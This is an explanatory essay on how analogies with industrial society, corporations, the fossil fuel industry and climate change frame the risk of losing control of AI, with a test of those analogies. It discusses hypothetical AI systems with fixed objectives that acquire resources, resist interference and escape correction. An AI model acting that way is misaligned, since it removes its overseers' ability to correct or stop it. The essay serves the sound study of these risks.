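# Comparing AI to industry, corporations and climate change: how the analogies frame the risk of losing control

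## What an analogy for AI risk claims and how to test it

People who worry that humans could lose control of artificial intelligence often explain the worry by comparing AI with large human systems that already seem hard to steer, usually industrial economies, profit-seeking corporations and the burning of fossil fuels. Some writers use these comparisons only as illustrations. Others treat them as evidence about what AI will do, or as a guide to what governments should do about it, and a comparison has to be much stronger to support those uses.

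Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the AI textbook that most universities use, offers one example. "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," he said in a Financial Times article by John Thornhill, which the NZ Herald reprinted. He described the industry as a machine with human components. In his account, society gave it one fixed objective, maximising profit, and it won by outwitting everybody else.

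The source of an analogy is the familiar case someone reasons from, and the target is the case they reason about. Russell's source is the fossil fuel industry and his target is AI. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that weakens the inference from one to the other. Oil companies, unlike computer programs, consist of people who can resign, leak documents or testify in court. Whether this difference weakens Russell's argument depends on exactly what he is claiming.

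### The terms behind the comparison

Russell's remark assumes what *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls the "standard model" of AI, in which designers build a system to optimise a fixed, known objective. Such a system is an optimiser, meaning one that selects actions because they score well on some objective. A program that learns to maximise a numerical reward fits this definition, and so does a company that chooses its projects by expected profit, which makes the comparison possible.

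A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from what the people who made it or depend on it want. Russell likes to illustrate this with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, gives the example of a household robot that is told to cook a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house, and cooks the cat. The robot does this because its objective doesn't account for the cat's sentimental value, not out of malice. More careful instructions would prevent this outcome, but Russell doubts that they solve the general problem. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his argument that nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat and weight them all correctly, or even know what the right ones are.

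Economists describe a similar omission with an older term, "externality", which means a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. For example, a power station's emissions warm the climate for everyone. Profit leaves out that cost, so a company that maximises profit has no reason of its own to avoid it. A carbon tax is meant to add the cost to the company's objective.

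Loss of control is a further step: a state in which people can no longer correct, redirect or stop a system whose effects matter to them. Misalignment alone does not get there, since anyone can switch off a misaligned chess program. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* supplies the link. A sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective would take steps in advance to make sure of achieving it, including acquiring resources and defending itself against interference. The fossil fuel industry appeals to Russell as a source because it looks like a real case of both troubles at once, a bad objective and a long failure to correct it. (Travis LaCroix and Yoshua Bengio have worked out a more formal version of the analogy between economic actors and learning machines.)

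### Sorting the likenesses from the differences

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a simple way to lay out an argument by analogy in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces her plainest example, in which someone compares Earth and the Moon in two columns to consider whether the Moon has humans. Both are spherical, and this known similarity is part of the positive analogy. Earth has an atmosphere and the Moon has none, and this known difference is part of the negative analogy. Earth has humans, but the Moon's column has a question mark, so this feature is part of the neutral analogy, which consists of features of the source (Earth) that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target (the Moon).

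The terms go back to John Maynard Keynes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* notes. Hesse read the table in two directions. The likenesses and differences run across the columns, and the connections between features, usually causal, run down each column. Whether a place can sustain people depends on its having air and not on its being round, so the Moon's lack of air defeats the argument for humans there, however many likenesses there are.

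Russell's comparison, sorted the same way, comes out roughly like this:

| | Fossil fuel industry | Advanced AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Selects actions by profit | Selects actions by reward or some other score |
| Positive analogy | Profit leaves out damage to the climate | The designers' objective leaves out things people care about |
| Negative analogy | Consists of people, with consciences and votes | Consists of software, which its operators can copy |
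| Neutral analogy | Kept growing long after scientists understood the harm | ? |

Counting the matching rows does not show how strong an analogy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but the likeness between the two relations, though real, gives no reason to conclude that equal line segments do too.

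Greater similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like present-day Mars than like the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But cold makes life less likely, so the microbes give stronger support for life on ancient Mars, even though it was less like Antarctica.

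Paul Bartha's theory of analogy replaces counting similarities with two conditions. First, there must be a clear connection within the source between the known similarities and the further feature that someone wants to carry over to the target. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference between the two that would prevent it. Testing an analogy then means finding out what produced the outcome in the source and checking whether it is also present in the target.

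When the test is applied to Russell's remark, the outcome to explain is that societies failed to rein in an industry whose harm they understood. One explanation is that a single-minded organisation had more money, expertise and patience than the officials who were supposed to oversee it. If so, the analogy carries over to any AI system that comes to outmatch its overseers. Another explanation is that voters wanted cheap energy and kept buying it, in which case the industry didn't need to outwit anyone, and the corresponding risk from AI is dependence. Both are probably partly true, so the strength of the comparison depends at least as much on the history of oil as on computer science, and people who quote the remark seldom discuss that history.

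Any such test has limits. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton describes analogies that looked excellent but failed. Heat flows from hot to cold much as a fluid would, so physicists wrongly inferred that it was a conserved substance. Observers inferred canals on Mars from lines that resembled them. Requiring a causal connection would not have prevented these errors, because each case had a plausible one. New facts about heat and Mars exposed the errors. Norton concludes that only a fact that covers both cases can justify the inference, and that researchers have to establish that fact case by case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves most analogical arguments without usable criteria, since the common fact is often what is in dispute. This is true of AI, where people disagree about whether powerful AI systems and oil companies share a dynamic. The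 analogy can direct attention to that question, but answering it requires evidence about AI.

### Four jobs for an analogy

How close an analogy must be depends on its purpose. Philosophers have long distinguished between the functions of analogy; *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, for example, separates teaching, suggesting a new hypothesis, and supporting a belief. A slightly different division is more useful for arguments about AI risk. An analogy can be used to prove that something is possible, estimate how likely it is, explain a mechanism, or suggest a remedy.

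An analogy needs the least evidence when it is used only to show that something is possible. If a sceptic holds that people always keep control of what they create, a single counterexample is enough, and it need not resemble AI in most respects. Philosophers of analogy therefore distinguish "worth taking seriously" from "probable to such and such a degree". Darwin wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree"; the rest of the support had to come from the large number of facts the hypothesis explained. Even a counterexample must match AI in the relevant feature. The oil industry may show that an organisation of people can escape correction, but a further argument is needed to show that software can.

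Comparisons with AI are weakest as estimates of likelihood, which need many cases. A single industry that resisted control, for example, can't show how often industries do. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a forum post that collects such comparisons, warns that anyone who uses an analogy to set a base rate (the share of similar cases that turned out a certain way) has to cover the whole class of cases, without cherry-picking. For Russell's argument, that class would have to include the industries that governments did bring under control, such as the makers of leaded petrol.

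Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. A refinery can therefore help explain a mechanism in a data centre, though the two look nothing alike. The same sequence has to occur in both: someone sets an objective that leaves out a harm, the optimiser finds actions that advance the objective but cause the harm, and its success gives it the means to resist correction. An analogy that holds for the first two steps but fails at the third can still explain part of the mechanism.

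Suggesting a remedy is the most demanding use of an analogy, at least when the aim is to copy the remedy. The best evidence comes from another analogy, the one with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from it. Hatz argues that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity, but that much of this literature instead uses the comparison to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failures, or to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Differences can also be useful, because finding out that a successful policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson, in Hatz's view. For example, several authors want to control advanced computer chips as governments control uranium. By working through the comparison, they find that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive,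 and that a trained AI model, once released, can spread in a way that has no nuclear parallel.

The same caution applies to Thornhill's parallel between carbon taxes and better-designed AI. The parallel describes the aim well, which is to make the decision-maker take account of what it leaves out. It offers little help with the method, because a carbon tax is charged on emissions that inspectors can measure in tonnes, and nobody has a comparable unit for the harm an AI system does.

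In conversation, people switch between these uses without noticing. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives a deliberately ordinary example: cigarettes may do more harm than good and governments regulate them, AI may do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI. An opponent can deny that the rules on cigarettes are justified, or point out a way in which AI is unlike tobacco, and the conversation soon turns to tobacco. It is often better to name the property that warrants regulation, such as imposing risks on people who have not consented, and argue directly that AI has it.

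### Three sources, and where they sit among the others

Three comparisons recur in arguments about losing control of AI. The first compares AI to industrial society as a whole, which critics since the nineteenth century have described as machinery that develops by its own logic while people adapt to it. The second compares AI to the corporation or the market, seen as an artificial optimiser that already exists and runs on people. The third compares AI to climate change, where damage builds up from many decisions, each sensible enough for whoever makes it, and which governments have tried to limit with treaties, taxes and scientific panels. Russell's fossil fuel industry belongs to both the second and the third, which is partly why it appeals and partly why it is hard to say what it is supposed to show.

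These are a small corner of a crowded field. In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveyed the field in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies, metaphors and framings that experts, officials and the public have applied to AI. Maas treats "analogy" and "metaphor" as more or less interchangeable and sorts the frames into five groups. (The rows of the table actually come to 56.)

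| Group | Frames | Examples | Closest to industry, markets or pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence: what AI is | 13 | Black box, brain, alien | "Intelligence technology", such as markets and bureaucracies |
| Operation: how AI works | 9 | Agent, pattern-matcher | Optimisation process |
| Relation: how people relate to AI | 10 | Tool, animal, moral patient | None |
| Function: how people use AI | 15 | Weapon, adviser, judge | Fourth industrial revolution; the new electricity |
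| Impact: side effects of AI | 9 | Usurper of human decisions | Environmental pollutant; societal pollutant; revolutionary technology |

Maas's scheme spreads the industrial comparisons across four groups, and each draws officials' attention to something different. Likening AI to a market or a bureaucracy raises the question of whether an agent serves those it is meant to serve. The optimisation frame draws attention to wrong targets, and the fourth industrial revolution frame to changes in the industrial base and political economy. The two pollution frames are further from Russell's point than they sound, because "environmental pollutant" refers to the literal footprint of AI's supply chain and energy use, and "societal pollutant" to the decay of reliable information online. Climate change has no row of its own but comes in indirectly, through proposals for an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental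 Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. Maas observes that such proposals imply a comparison between AI and climate change.

Maas claims more broadly that metaphors affect technology policy at five stages, beginning with invention. Calling the electric car a "computer on wheels" arguably helped to keep engineers and investors interested through a slump in the early 2000s. Soviet philosophers rejected the likeness between humans and machines, which pushed research in the country away from thinking machines. At the second stage, metaphors influence which disciplines study a technology's effects. The likeness between software code and legal text, for example, drew lawyers into closer work on code. At the third stage, metaphors affect the regulatory agenda. Vivid accounts of injuries helped campaigns to ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, though a similar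 approach has helped the campaign against "killer robots" less.

During policymaking, the fourth stage, a metaphor favours some policy instruments over others. Calling AI a "product" makes product-safety law look like the natural fit. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, in its summary of Maas, this frame can hide dangers that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights that do not resemble consumer injuries. The last stage is legislation and the courts. In copyright suits over image generators, plaintiffs described the models as collage tools, which suggests copying. Critics of that description compared the models instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement, which suggests fair use.

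Most of this evidence comes from case histories, where it is hard to separate the effect of a metaphor from the interests of the people who chose it. For example, the US military described "cyberspace" as a domain of war like land or sea and later acquired a Cyber Command, but it presumably had other reasons for wanting one. Maas does not claim that metaphors decide policy, and cites a 2011 experiment in which the metaphor used for crime shifted people's preferences but did not change the majority view.

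Maas recommends asking of any metaphor which features it highlights, whether it captures them well, what it hides, what the alternatives were, and which policies and institutions it favours. The metaphor of data as oil has already been examined this way. It presents data as the property of whoever extracts it, and draws attention away from where the data came from and whether anyone misused it. In Maas's view a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less tenuous or suited to a purpose. That seems right when a metaphor is used as a label, but too lenient when someone draws a conclusion from it. Someone who infers that AI will escape correction because the oil industry did is making a claim, and a comparison using Hesse's columns can count against it.

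Research on AI metaphors has grown quickly but unevenly since Maas's review. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of the newer studies, lists pollution metaphors among the gaps because, although people often talk about AI "slop" and contaminated data, little academic work examines how that language affects the solutions they favor.

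## Industrial society as a machine that nobody steers, 1863 to 1980

The oldest comparisons between machines and society date from the early nineteenth century, when writers used the familiar machine to make sense of a society that factories were changing. Russell's comparison runs in the opposite direction. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) collects several early examples. Thomas Carlyle complained in 1829 that people had "grown mechanical in head and heart". In 1835 Andrew Ure, who admired the factory system, described the factory as a vast automaton with mechanical organs and intellectual organs (the workers), all subordinate to one self-regulating force. Karl Marx, a critic of the system, saw a "mechanical monster" whose body filled whole factories.

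Writers on AI now use industrial society to explain a machine, reversing the older comparison, and this makes the analogy slightly circular. Industrial society looks like a runaway machine partly because people have described it as one for two hundred years, so the likeness can't count as independent evidence about AI. A specific account of how people lost control of a system they built can count. Between 1863 and 1980 a handful of writers proposed such accounts, which differ more than their shared image of a runaway machine suggests.

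### Butler on dependence

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, published a letter in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* under the name "Cellarius". According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on early ideas about machine evolution, he had found a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after reaching the colony and had already published a dialogue for and against Darwin's theory. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler applies the theory to levers, clocks and steam engines, and asks what sort of creature will succeed humans as ruler of the earth.

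Steam engines don't breed, so Butler proposed that people select among them by usefulness. In his account, which doesn't require machines to want anything, people keep and copy the machines that serve them best. The machines improve, people come to rely on them more, and a growing number of people spend their working lives tending them.

Butler expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, well fed and probably better off than in their "present wild state". He thought the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to build and repair them. But he saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and he pointed out that factories already used machinery to make machinery.

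Butler's letter ends by calling for a war to the death against every machine. He wrote that if anyone replies that such a war is impossible, this shows that human servitude has already begun.

That inference is too quick, because a society can be unable to abolish a whole class of things and still be able to correct particular ones. People could not give up farming either, but few would say that wheat controls them. Victorian Britain could not do without steam, but Parliament passed laws on factory hours, boilers and railway brakes. The dependence Butler described does make loss of control more likely, because the more a society depends on a system, the more disruptive it is to switch it off, even for repairs.

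Butler recalled in a later preface to *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872, that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel, the country of Erewhon has got rid of its machinery, persuaded by a treatise called *The Book of the Machines*. The scholar who wrote the treatise considers existing machines harmless but fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". He wants to destroy the most advanced ones while people still can.

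A later chapter of the novel adds competition, which the letter had mostly left out. Machines can't struggle against one another as animals do, so people do it for them. Anyone who fails to adopt the better machine and scrap the worse one falls behind rivals who do, so one person's reluctance stops nothing. The scholar predicts that the bondage will come too gradually to shock anybody. Butler also presents the opposing view through a second scholar, who regards machines as extra limbs, no more separate from people than a spade is from the arm that digs with it. The Erewhonians side with the first scholar and destroy every machine that has been in use for less than 271 years.

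### Wiener, Samuel and the speed of machines

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took Butler half seriously. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he called Butler's statements "incisive figures of speech" more than science, because nobody in the 1870s understood how automatic machines behave. The book also discusses a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, imagined by the Dominican friar Père Dubarle, which would gather data on markets and public opinion and calculate the state's best move. Wiener thought this machine far too crude to take over, but he feared that some people would use such machines to control the rest, or that political leaders would adopt techniques so indifferent to human possibility that a machine might as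 well have devised them. He thought both sides in the Cold War already had something like Dubarle's machine, a "machine-like group of men" who treated policy as a game to win.

Near the end of the book Wiener extended the point to organisations in general. If an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that the parts are human. He called bureaus, armies, laboratories and corporations "machines of flesh and blood", and warned that people who hand decisions to them, or to machines of metal, will get right answers only if they ask the right questions. (Since 2010 several writers have used the same likeness in reverse, to describe corporations as a kind of AI that already exists.)

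The physicist and historian Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to the 1989 reprint of Wiener's book, notes that the first edition attacked organisations in which all orders come from above and none return. In cybernetic terms, these organisations lack feedback. A thermostat works because it measures the temperature of the room, whereas a ministry that sends out orders and receives no information back cannot tell when it has gone wrong.

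By the end of the decade, Wiener attributed some of the danger to the machines themselves. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) pointed to programs that played checkers (draughts) and learned by changing how heavily they weighted different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them. For Wiener this showed that a machine only has to be faster than people, not cleverer, to escape its maker's effective control. He granted that humans may eventually be able to understand everything a machine does, but that understanding can come long after the machine has finished the job, just as a driver with good brakes can still hit a wall by reacting too slowly.

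An off switch does not solve this problem, because operators may not know that they should use it. Wiener compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand up because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. In his plainest example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine too fast to interrupt "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. Russell and other AI researchers still quote that sentence.

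The disaster in the bottle factory requires both an objective that ignores whether anyone wants the bottles and a delay before the owner learns that they aren't selling. It involves no rebellion and hardly any intelligence. An owner who heard about the unsold stock on the first day would change the setting.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had taught a computer to play checkers, replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, malfunctions aside, produces nothing that someone has not put in. He says any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". Burck (1964) explains Samuel's reasoning in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long report for *Fortune*. Samuel held that teaching a machine to be intelligent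 takes more understanding than the machine ends up with, so human control should grow along with human understanding. He allowed one exception, an artificial brain as complex as a person's, but thought building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

Samuel was right that a checkers program has no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't require one. Everything the bottle factory does follows from the owner's instruction. The danger lies in what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions", because an instruction to maximise output implies many actions that the owner never considered. Samuel's claim that understanding has to come first was reasonable in 1960 but has proved wrong. Engineers now produce their most capable systems by training them on data, and work out how they function afterwards, if at all. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still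 described Wiener's later concern as an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought that events had shown it to be largely unjustified, which was a reasonable view of the computers of that time.

Burck also reported a fear that did not depend on machines having a will. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had warned in *Science* that computers' neat, consistent answers would tempt people to stop making value judgements. Planners might, for example, let a program choose a highway's route on physical factors alone and forget to ask whether the road will be ugly. Burck thought this too gloomy, since a company that left its decisions to a machine would easily lose to smarter competitors. Butler's scholar had claimed the reverse, that competition drives people to rely on machines. Both can be right, because competition punishes people for delegating to a machine that decides badly and rewards them for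 delegating to one that decides well. Burck's safeguard therefore gets weaker as the machines get better.

### Ellul and Winner on means that take over

Jacques Ellul, a French historian of law and lay theologian, was more concerned with methods than with machines. His book *La Technique* was published in 1954 and appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. By "technique" he meant any method that people have rationally developed for efficiency, including assembly lines, filing systems, propaganda, school tests and police procedure.

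Ellul argued, roughly, that once people can measure and compare the results of different methods, one method comes out as the best. In his view, a manager or a general then has little left to decide, because using a worse method looks irresponsible and a rival will use the better one anyway. Good intentions don't change this much, since a well-meaning manager compares the same numbers. Each new technique also causes problems that people solve with further techniques, so the number of techniques keeps growing. Ellul thought all this held under communism as well as capitalism. Hong quotes his conclusion that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy".

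Ellul's argument is weakest in its use of the word "efficient". A method is efficient only relative to a goal, and somebody has to set the goal. A hospital that counts operations per day would settle on different methods from one that counts patients still alive after five years. Ellul tends to write as though the measure came with the method. This objection does not apply to the more modest claim that organisations tend to favour goals they can measure and then choose methods by those measures, often against the wishes of the people inside.

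Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, wanted to keep what was sound in Ellul and drop the fatalism. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he asked "What governs?" rather than "Who governs?". In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he asked whether certain necessities rule an advanced technological society regardless of who holds power. He described two processes through which that could happen, in enough detail for others to look for them.

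Technological drift is the gradual build-up of commitments that nobody chose as a whole. The Society Pages, a sociology site, uses the car as an example. A car is of little use without roads, petrol and traffic control, which in turn need their own equipment and administrators. A society that has cars therefore needs what Winner calls "the entire set of means to the means". People who bought cars in 1910 wanted a quicker trip to town, but millions of purchases like theirs led to suburbs where nobody can buy milk on foot, which none of them had decided to live in.

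Reverse adaptation happens when people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. The book excerpt provided by Mars Hill Audio, a Christian audio publisher, connects it with the sociologist Robert Merton's complaint that technique turns means into ends. Wiener had told a similar, comic story about an engineer who bought an expensive player piano and cared about the mechanism but not the music. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986) gives a weightier example. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that handled the fruit roughly, so breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes. For the industry, a good tomato came to mean one that a machine could pick. The harvester made sense only on large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

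Drift makes a course difficult to leave, whereas reverse adaptation makes people less inclined to leave it. Reverse adaptation also makes misalignment harder to detect. Once people's wants have shifted to match the system's aims, a survey of satisfied users would reveal no problem.

### Delay in the world model and in the control of technology

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, presented a computer model of the runaway industrial society. The Club of Rome, an association of scientists, officials and businesspeople, had commissioned the work from a group at MIT. The model, World3, simulated population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100.

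Two loops drive growth in the model. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, some of which goes into building more factories. Other loops restrain growth, as pollution damages health and crops and scarcer resources cost more to extract, but they act late. In the book's example of this delay, if the world had begun to cut its use of the pesticide DDT in 1970, the amount in fish would have kept rising for about a decade and would not have returned to its 1970 level until 1995.

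Delay is especially dangerous when something grows exponentially. If a quantity grows at a yearly rate *g* and a warning arrives *d* years late, the quantity has already multiplied by e^(*gd*). World industrial output was growing by about 7% a year in the 1960s, so in a ten-year delay it would multiply by e^0.7, or roughly double, before anyone reacted. The system would then be far beyond the level at which the warning would have been useful, which the book calls overshoot.

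In the model's standard run, output grows into the twenty-first century and then collapses as resources run short. With twice the resources, output still collapses, because of pollution. Policies to stabilise population and industry lead to a steady state if governments start them in 1975, but the same policies fail if governments wait until 2000. The model produces these collapses without greed, deception or a machine that resists control, because people respond to the harm after they feel it, and by then growth has gone too far.

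The model can't show that real people respond that late, because the team wrote the delays into the equations. A group at the University of Sussex reran it in 1973 and found that steady improvements of a percent or two a year in resource supply, recycling and pollution control could put off the collapse indefinitely. Economists objected that World3 had no prices, which normally rise before a resource runs out and give people a reason to find substitutes. This objection works well for copper, which somebody owns and sells, but less well for pollution, an externality that has no price unless a government imposes one.

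David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, applied the problem of delay to single technologies. The Collingridge dilemma, from his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that control is easy before anyone knows a technology's effects and hard once those effects are clear. His example is again the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood what cars do to air and cities, they had rebuilt their cities around the car. As Winner's account of drift explains, control gets harder because so much else has come to depend on the technology.

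Collingridge did not put much faith in better forecasts. He advised governments to keep their decisions corrigible, by maintaining alternatives, watching for errors, and avoiding commitments that would make an error ruinous. (AI safety researchers later adopted "corrigible" for systems that let people correct them.)

Leaded petrol fits the dilemma only in part. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government realised the danger. At least one expert foresaw the harm while control was still easy, but the companies went ahead. Half a century later, when nearly every car ran on the fuel, governments began to phase it out and eventually succeeded. People often fail to foresee a technology's harms early and are unable to control them later, but this case shows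 that neither failure is inevitable.

### Whether the machine is only its owners

General Motors and Standard Oil set up the company that sold leaded petrol, and American officials let it carry on. This suggests that the whole tradition may blame machines for choices made by owners and governments. Marx had already written in *Capital* that workers needed time to learn to distinguish machinery from the use that capital makes of it. If this criticism is right, describing technology as out of control also protects the people who control it, because nobody can sue a historical process or vote it out. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

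The complaint hardly applies to the early Wiener, who himself said that the danger comes "from what man makes of" the machine. It is strongest against Ellul. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner, which would have crossed oceans faster, after a long fight over cost, noise and pollution. Ellul could answer that the aircraft was inefficient once all the costs were counted. But then "efficient" means whatever people end up choosing, and no choice could contradict his theory.

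Winner concedes that nobody can understand a technology well while ignoring the social and economic forces behind it, but he objects that this point, taken literally, implies that technical things do not matter at all. The tomato harvester shows why he resists this. He finds no plot against small growers in its history, but a public university did choose to develop a machine that suited large farms when it could have worked on something else. Once the harvester was on sale, small growers had far fewer options. They could carry on as before only if they could live on the price that mechanised farms were willing to accept.

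A rough way to tell these situations apart is to imagine a different person in the same position. A different research director might have produced a different harvester, and in that case the objection is correct and the remedy is ordinary politics. A different small grower, however, would probably also have gone out of business, because everyone in that position faces the same incentives and dependencies, even though these consist only of other people's decisions. Butler's competition, Winner's drift and the delays in World3 are all claims of this second kind. They do not require the machine to have a will, and replacing the people in charge would not refute them.

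All of these systems still depended on people, who could refuse to cooperate. Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology and cities, thought this was a weakness for the rulers. He called a society that combined bureaucracy with large-scale technology the "megamachine", and he called the inventors of nuclear bombs and computers the pyramid builders of the age. In a 1964 article that Hong discusses, Mumford argued that automation was ending the megamachine's dependence on "resistant and sometimes actively disobedient" humans. He wanted people to stay disobedient, and admired the astronaut John Glenn, who insisted on flying his spacecraft by hand when the automatic control began to malfunction. Glenn could do this because the capsule's designers had given it manual controls.

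## Corporations and markets described as existing AI, 2010 to 2026

Companies, like Mumford's megamachine, depend on people who can disobey. Wiener had already likened companies to machines, and since about 2010 several writers have gone further and described corporations as artificial intelligences that already exist. Some do this to make the danger from AI easier to imagine, and others to argue that people who fear AI are afraid of the wrong thing.

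The comparison usually treats three claims as one: that a corporation is an agent with its own goals, that those goals are misaligned with what people want, and that people have lost control of it. None of these implies the others. A river in flood, for example, is out of control but has no goals.

### Corporations and markets as agents

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argues in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that corporations fit a textbook definition of an agent. The AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation gathers information, makes plans, signs contracts and sues people. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases and most in the minds and skills of its staff. It also reasons, in a sense,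 when someone proposes a decision and colleagues check it against the company's goals before anyone acts.

Kuipers also has to show that a corporation is an agent distinct from the people in it. His evidence is that Apple got rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if Jobs and Apple were the same agent. He accepts that this could be called office politics, but he sees such politics as the way a company makes decisions, much as competing signals between neurons determine what an animal does. A tiny firm is not independent of its owners in this way.

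The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, which senses and acts, so meeting it shows little about how a system will behave. Kuipers extends it to unions, churches, charities and governments, and he denies that any of them has a conscience or an imagination apart from those of its members.

Other writers make the same comparison more loosely. The computer designer Danny Hillis (2015), in his Edge essay *I Think, Therefore AI*, calls governments and corporations "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions" that people designed to serve them. A talk also published by Edge adds that such bodies are already developing goals that differ from those of their creators, their owners and the people who sustain them. *The Handover* (Runciman, 2023), by a Cambridge political scientist, describes states and corporations as robots that people began to build a few hundred years ago. According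 to the Publishers Weekly review, these "artificial persons" pursue projects that outlive their members and handle more information than any individual could. Kirkus Reviews quotes the book's qualification that they are "both like and unlike AIs". If the state is a machine too, regulating companies becomes awkward, because it means using one machine to restrain another.

A market is harder to describe as an agent than a corporation is, because it has no board and makes no plans. In a 2023 essay for *The Economist*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compared large language models with markets and bureaucracies because all of them condense more knowledge than anyone could hold into a form people can use. A drought on another continent, for example, reaches a baker as a higher price for flour. This comparison doesn't depend on markets having goals, so it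 supports older worries about what prices and official categories leave out more than it supports fears of a takeover.

Carissimo and Korecki (2024), in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, do treat capital as an agent, and define it with the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. An agent in their model is a rule that takes the history of past observations and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. An action at time *i* may yield a reward *r*ᵢ, which consists of new units of capital, so the capital accumulated by time *t* is

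*G*ₜ = *r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*ₜ.

The number of observations and actions available to a holder of capital grows in proportion to *G*, so whoever has more capital can do more things, some of which produce more capital. This is a fair description of how fortunes grow. But the model can't show that capital has a goal, because one of its propositions states that a capital agent aims to increase its capital, much as the World3 team wrote the delays into that model's equations.

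### Why a company's aims might differ from people's

In an essay that Common Dreams published in late 2017, the writer Jeremy Lent traces the misalignment to the law. He describes corporations as legal constructions designed to maximise returns to investors above all else, and thinks a human with the same character would be a sociopath.

Kuipers had already examined the legal part of this claim and found it overstated. A Michigan court ruled in 1919, in a case against Ford, that a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against directors of Craigslist, who had protected the company's culture at the expense of a shareholder, eBay. But courts normally presume that directors act in the company's interest, and a 1985 Delaware decision allowed a board fighting a takeover to weigh the effects on customers, employees and the community. The board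 must get the highest price only when a sale has become inevitable. Kuipers concludes that directors may legally look after other people if they can justify it by the long-term value to shareholders.

In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, the science fiction writer Charles Stross (2018) bases his argument on companies' need to survive instead of on law. He starts from the paperclip maximiser, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. Companies have different official purposes, such as selling beer or life insurance, but they all need revenue, because without it they go bankrupt or get bought by a bigger company. AI researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Stross doesn't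 think companies are pure maximisers, since they also expand into new areas and indulge whoever is in charge.

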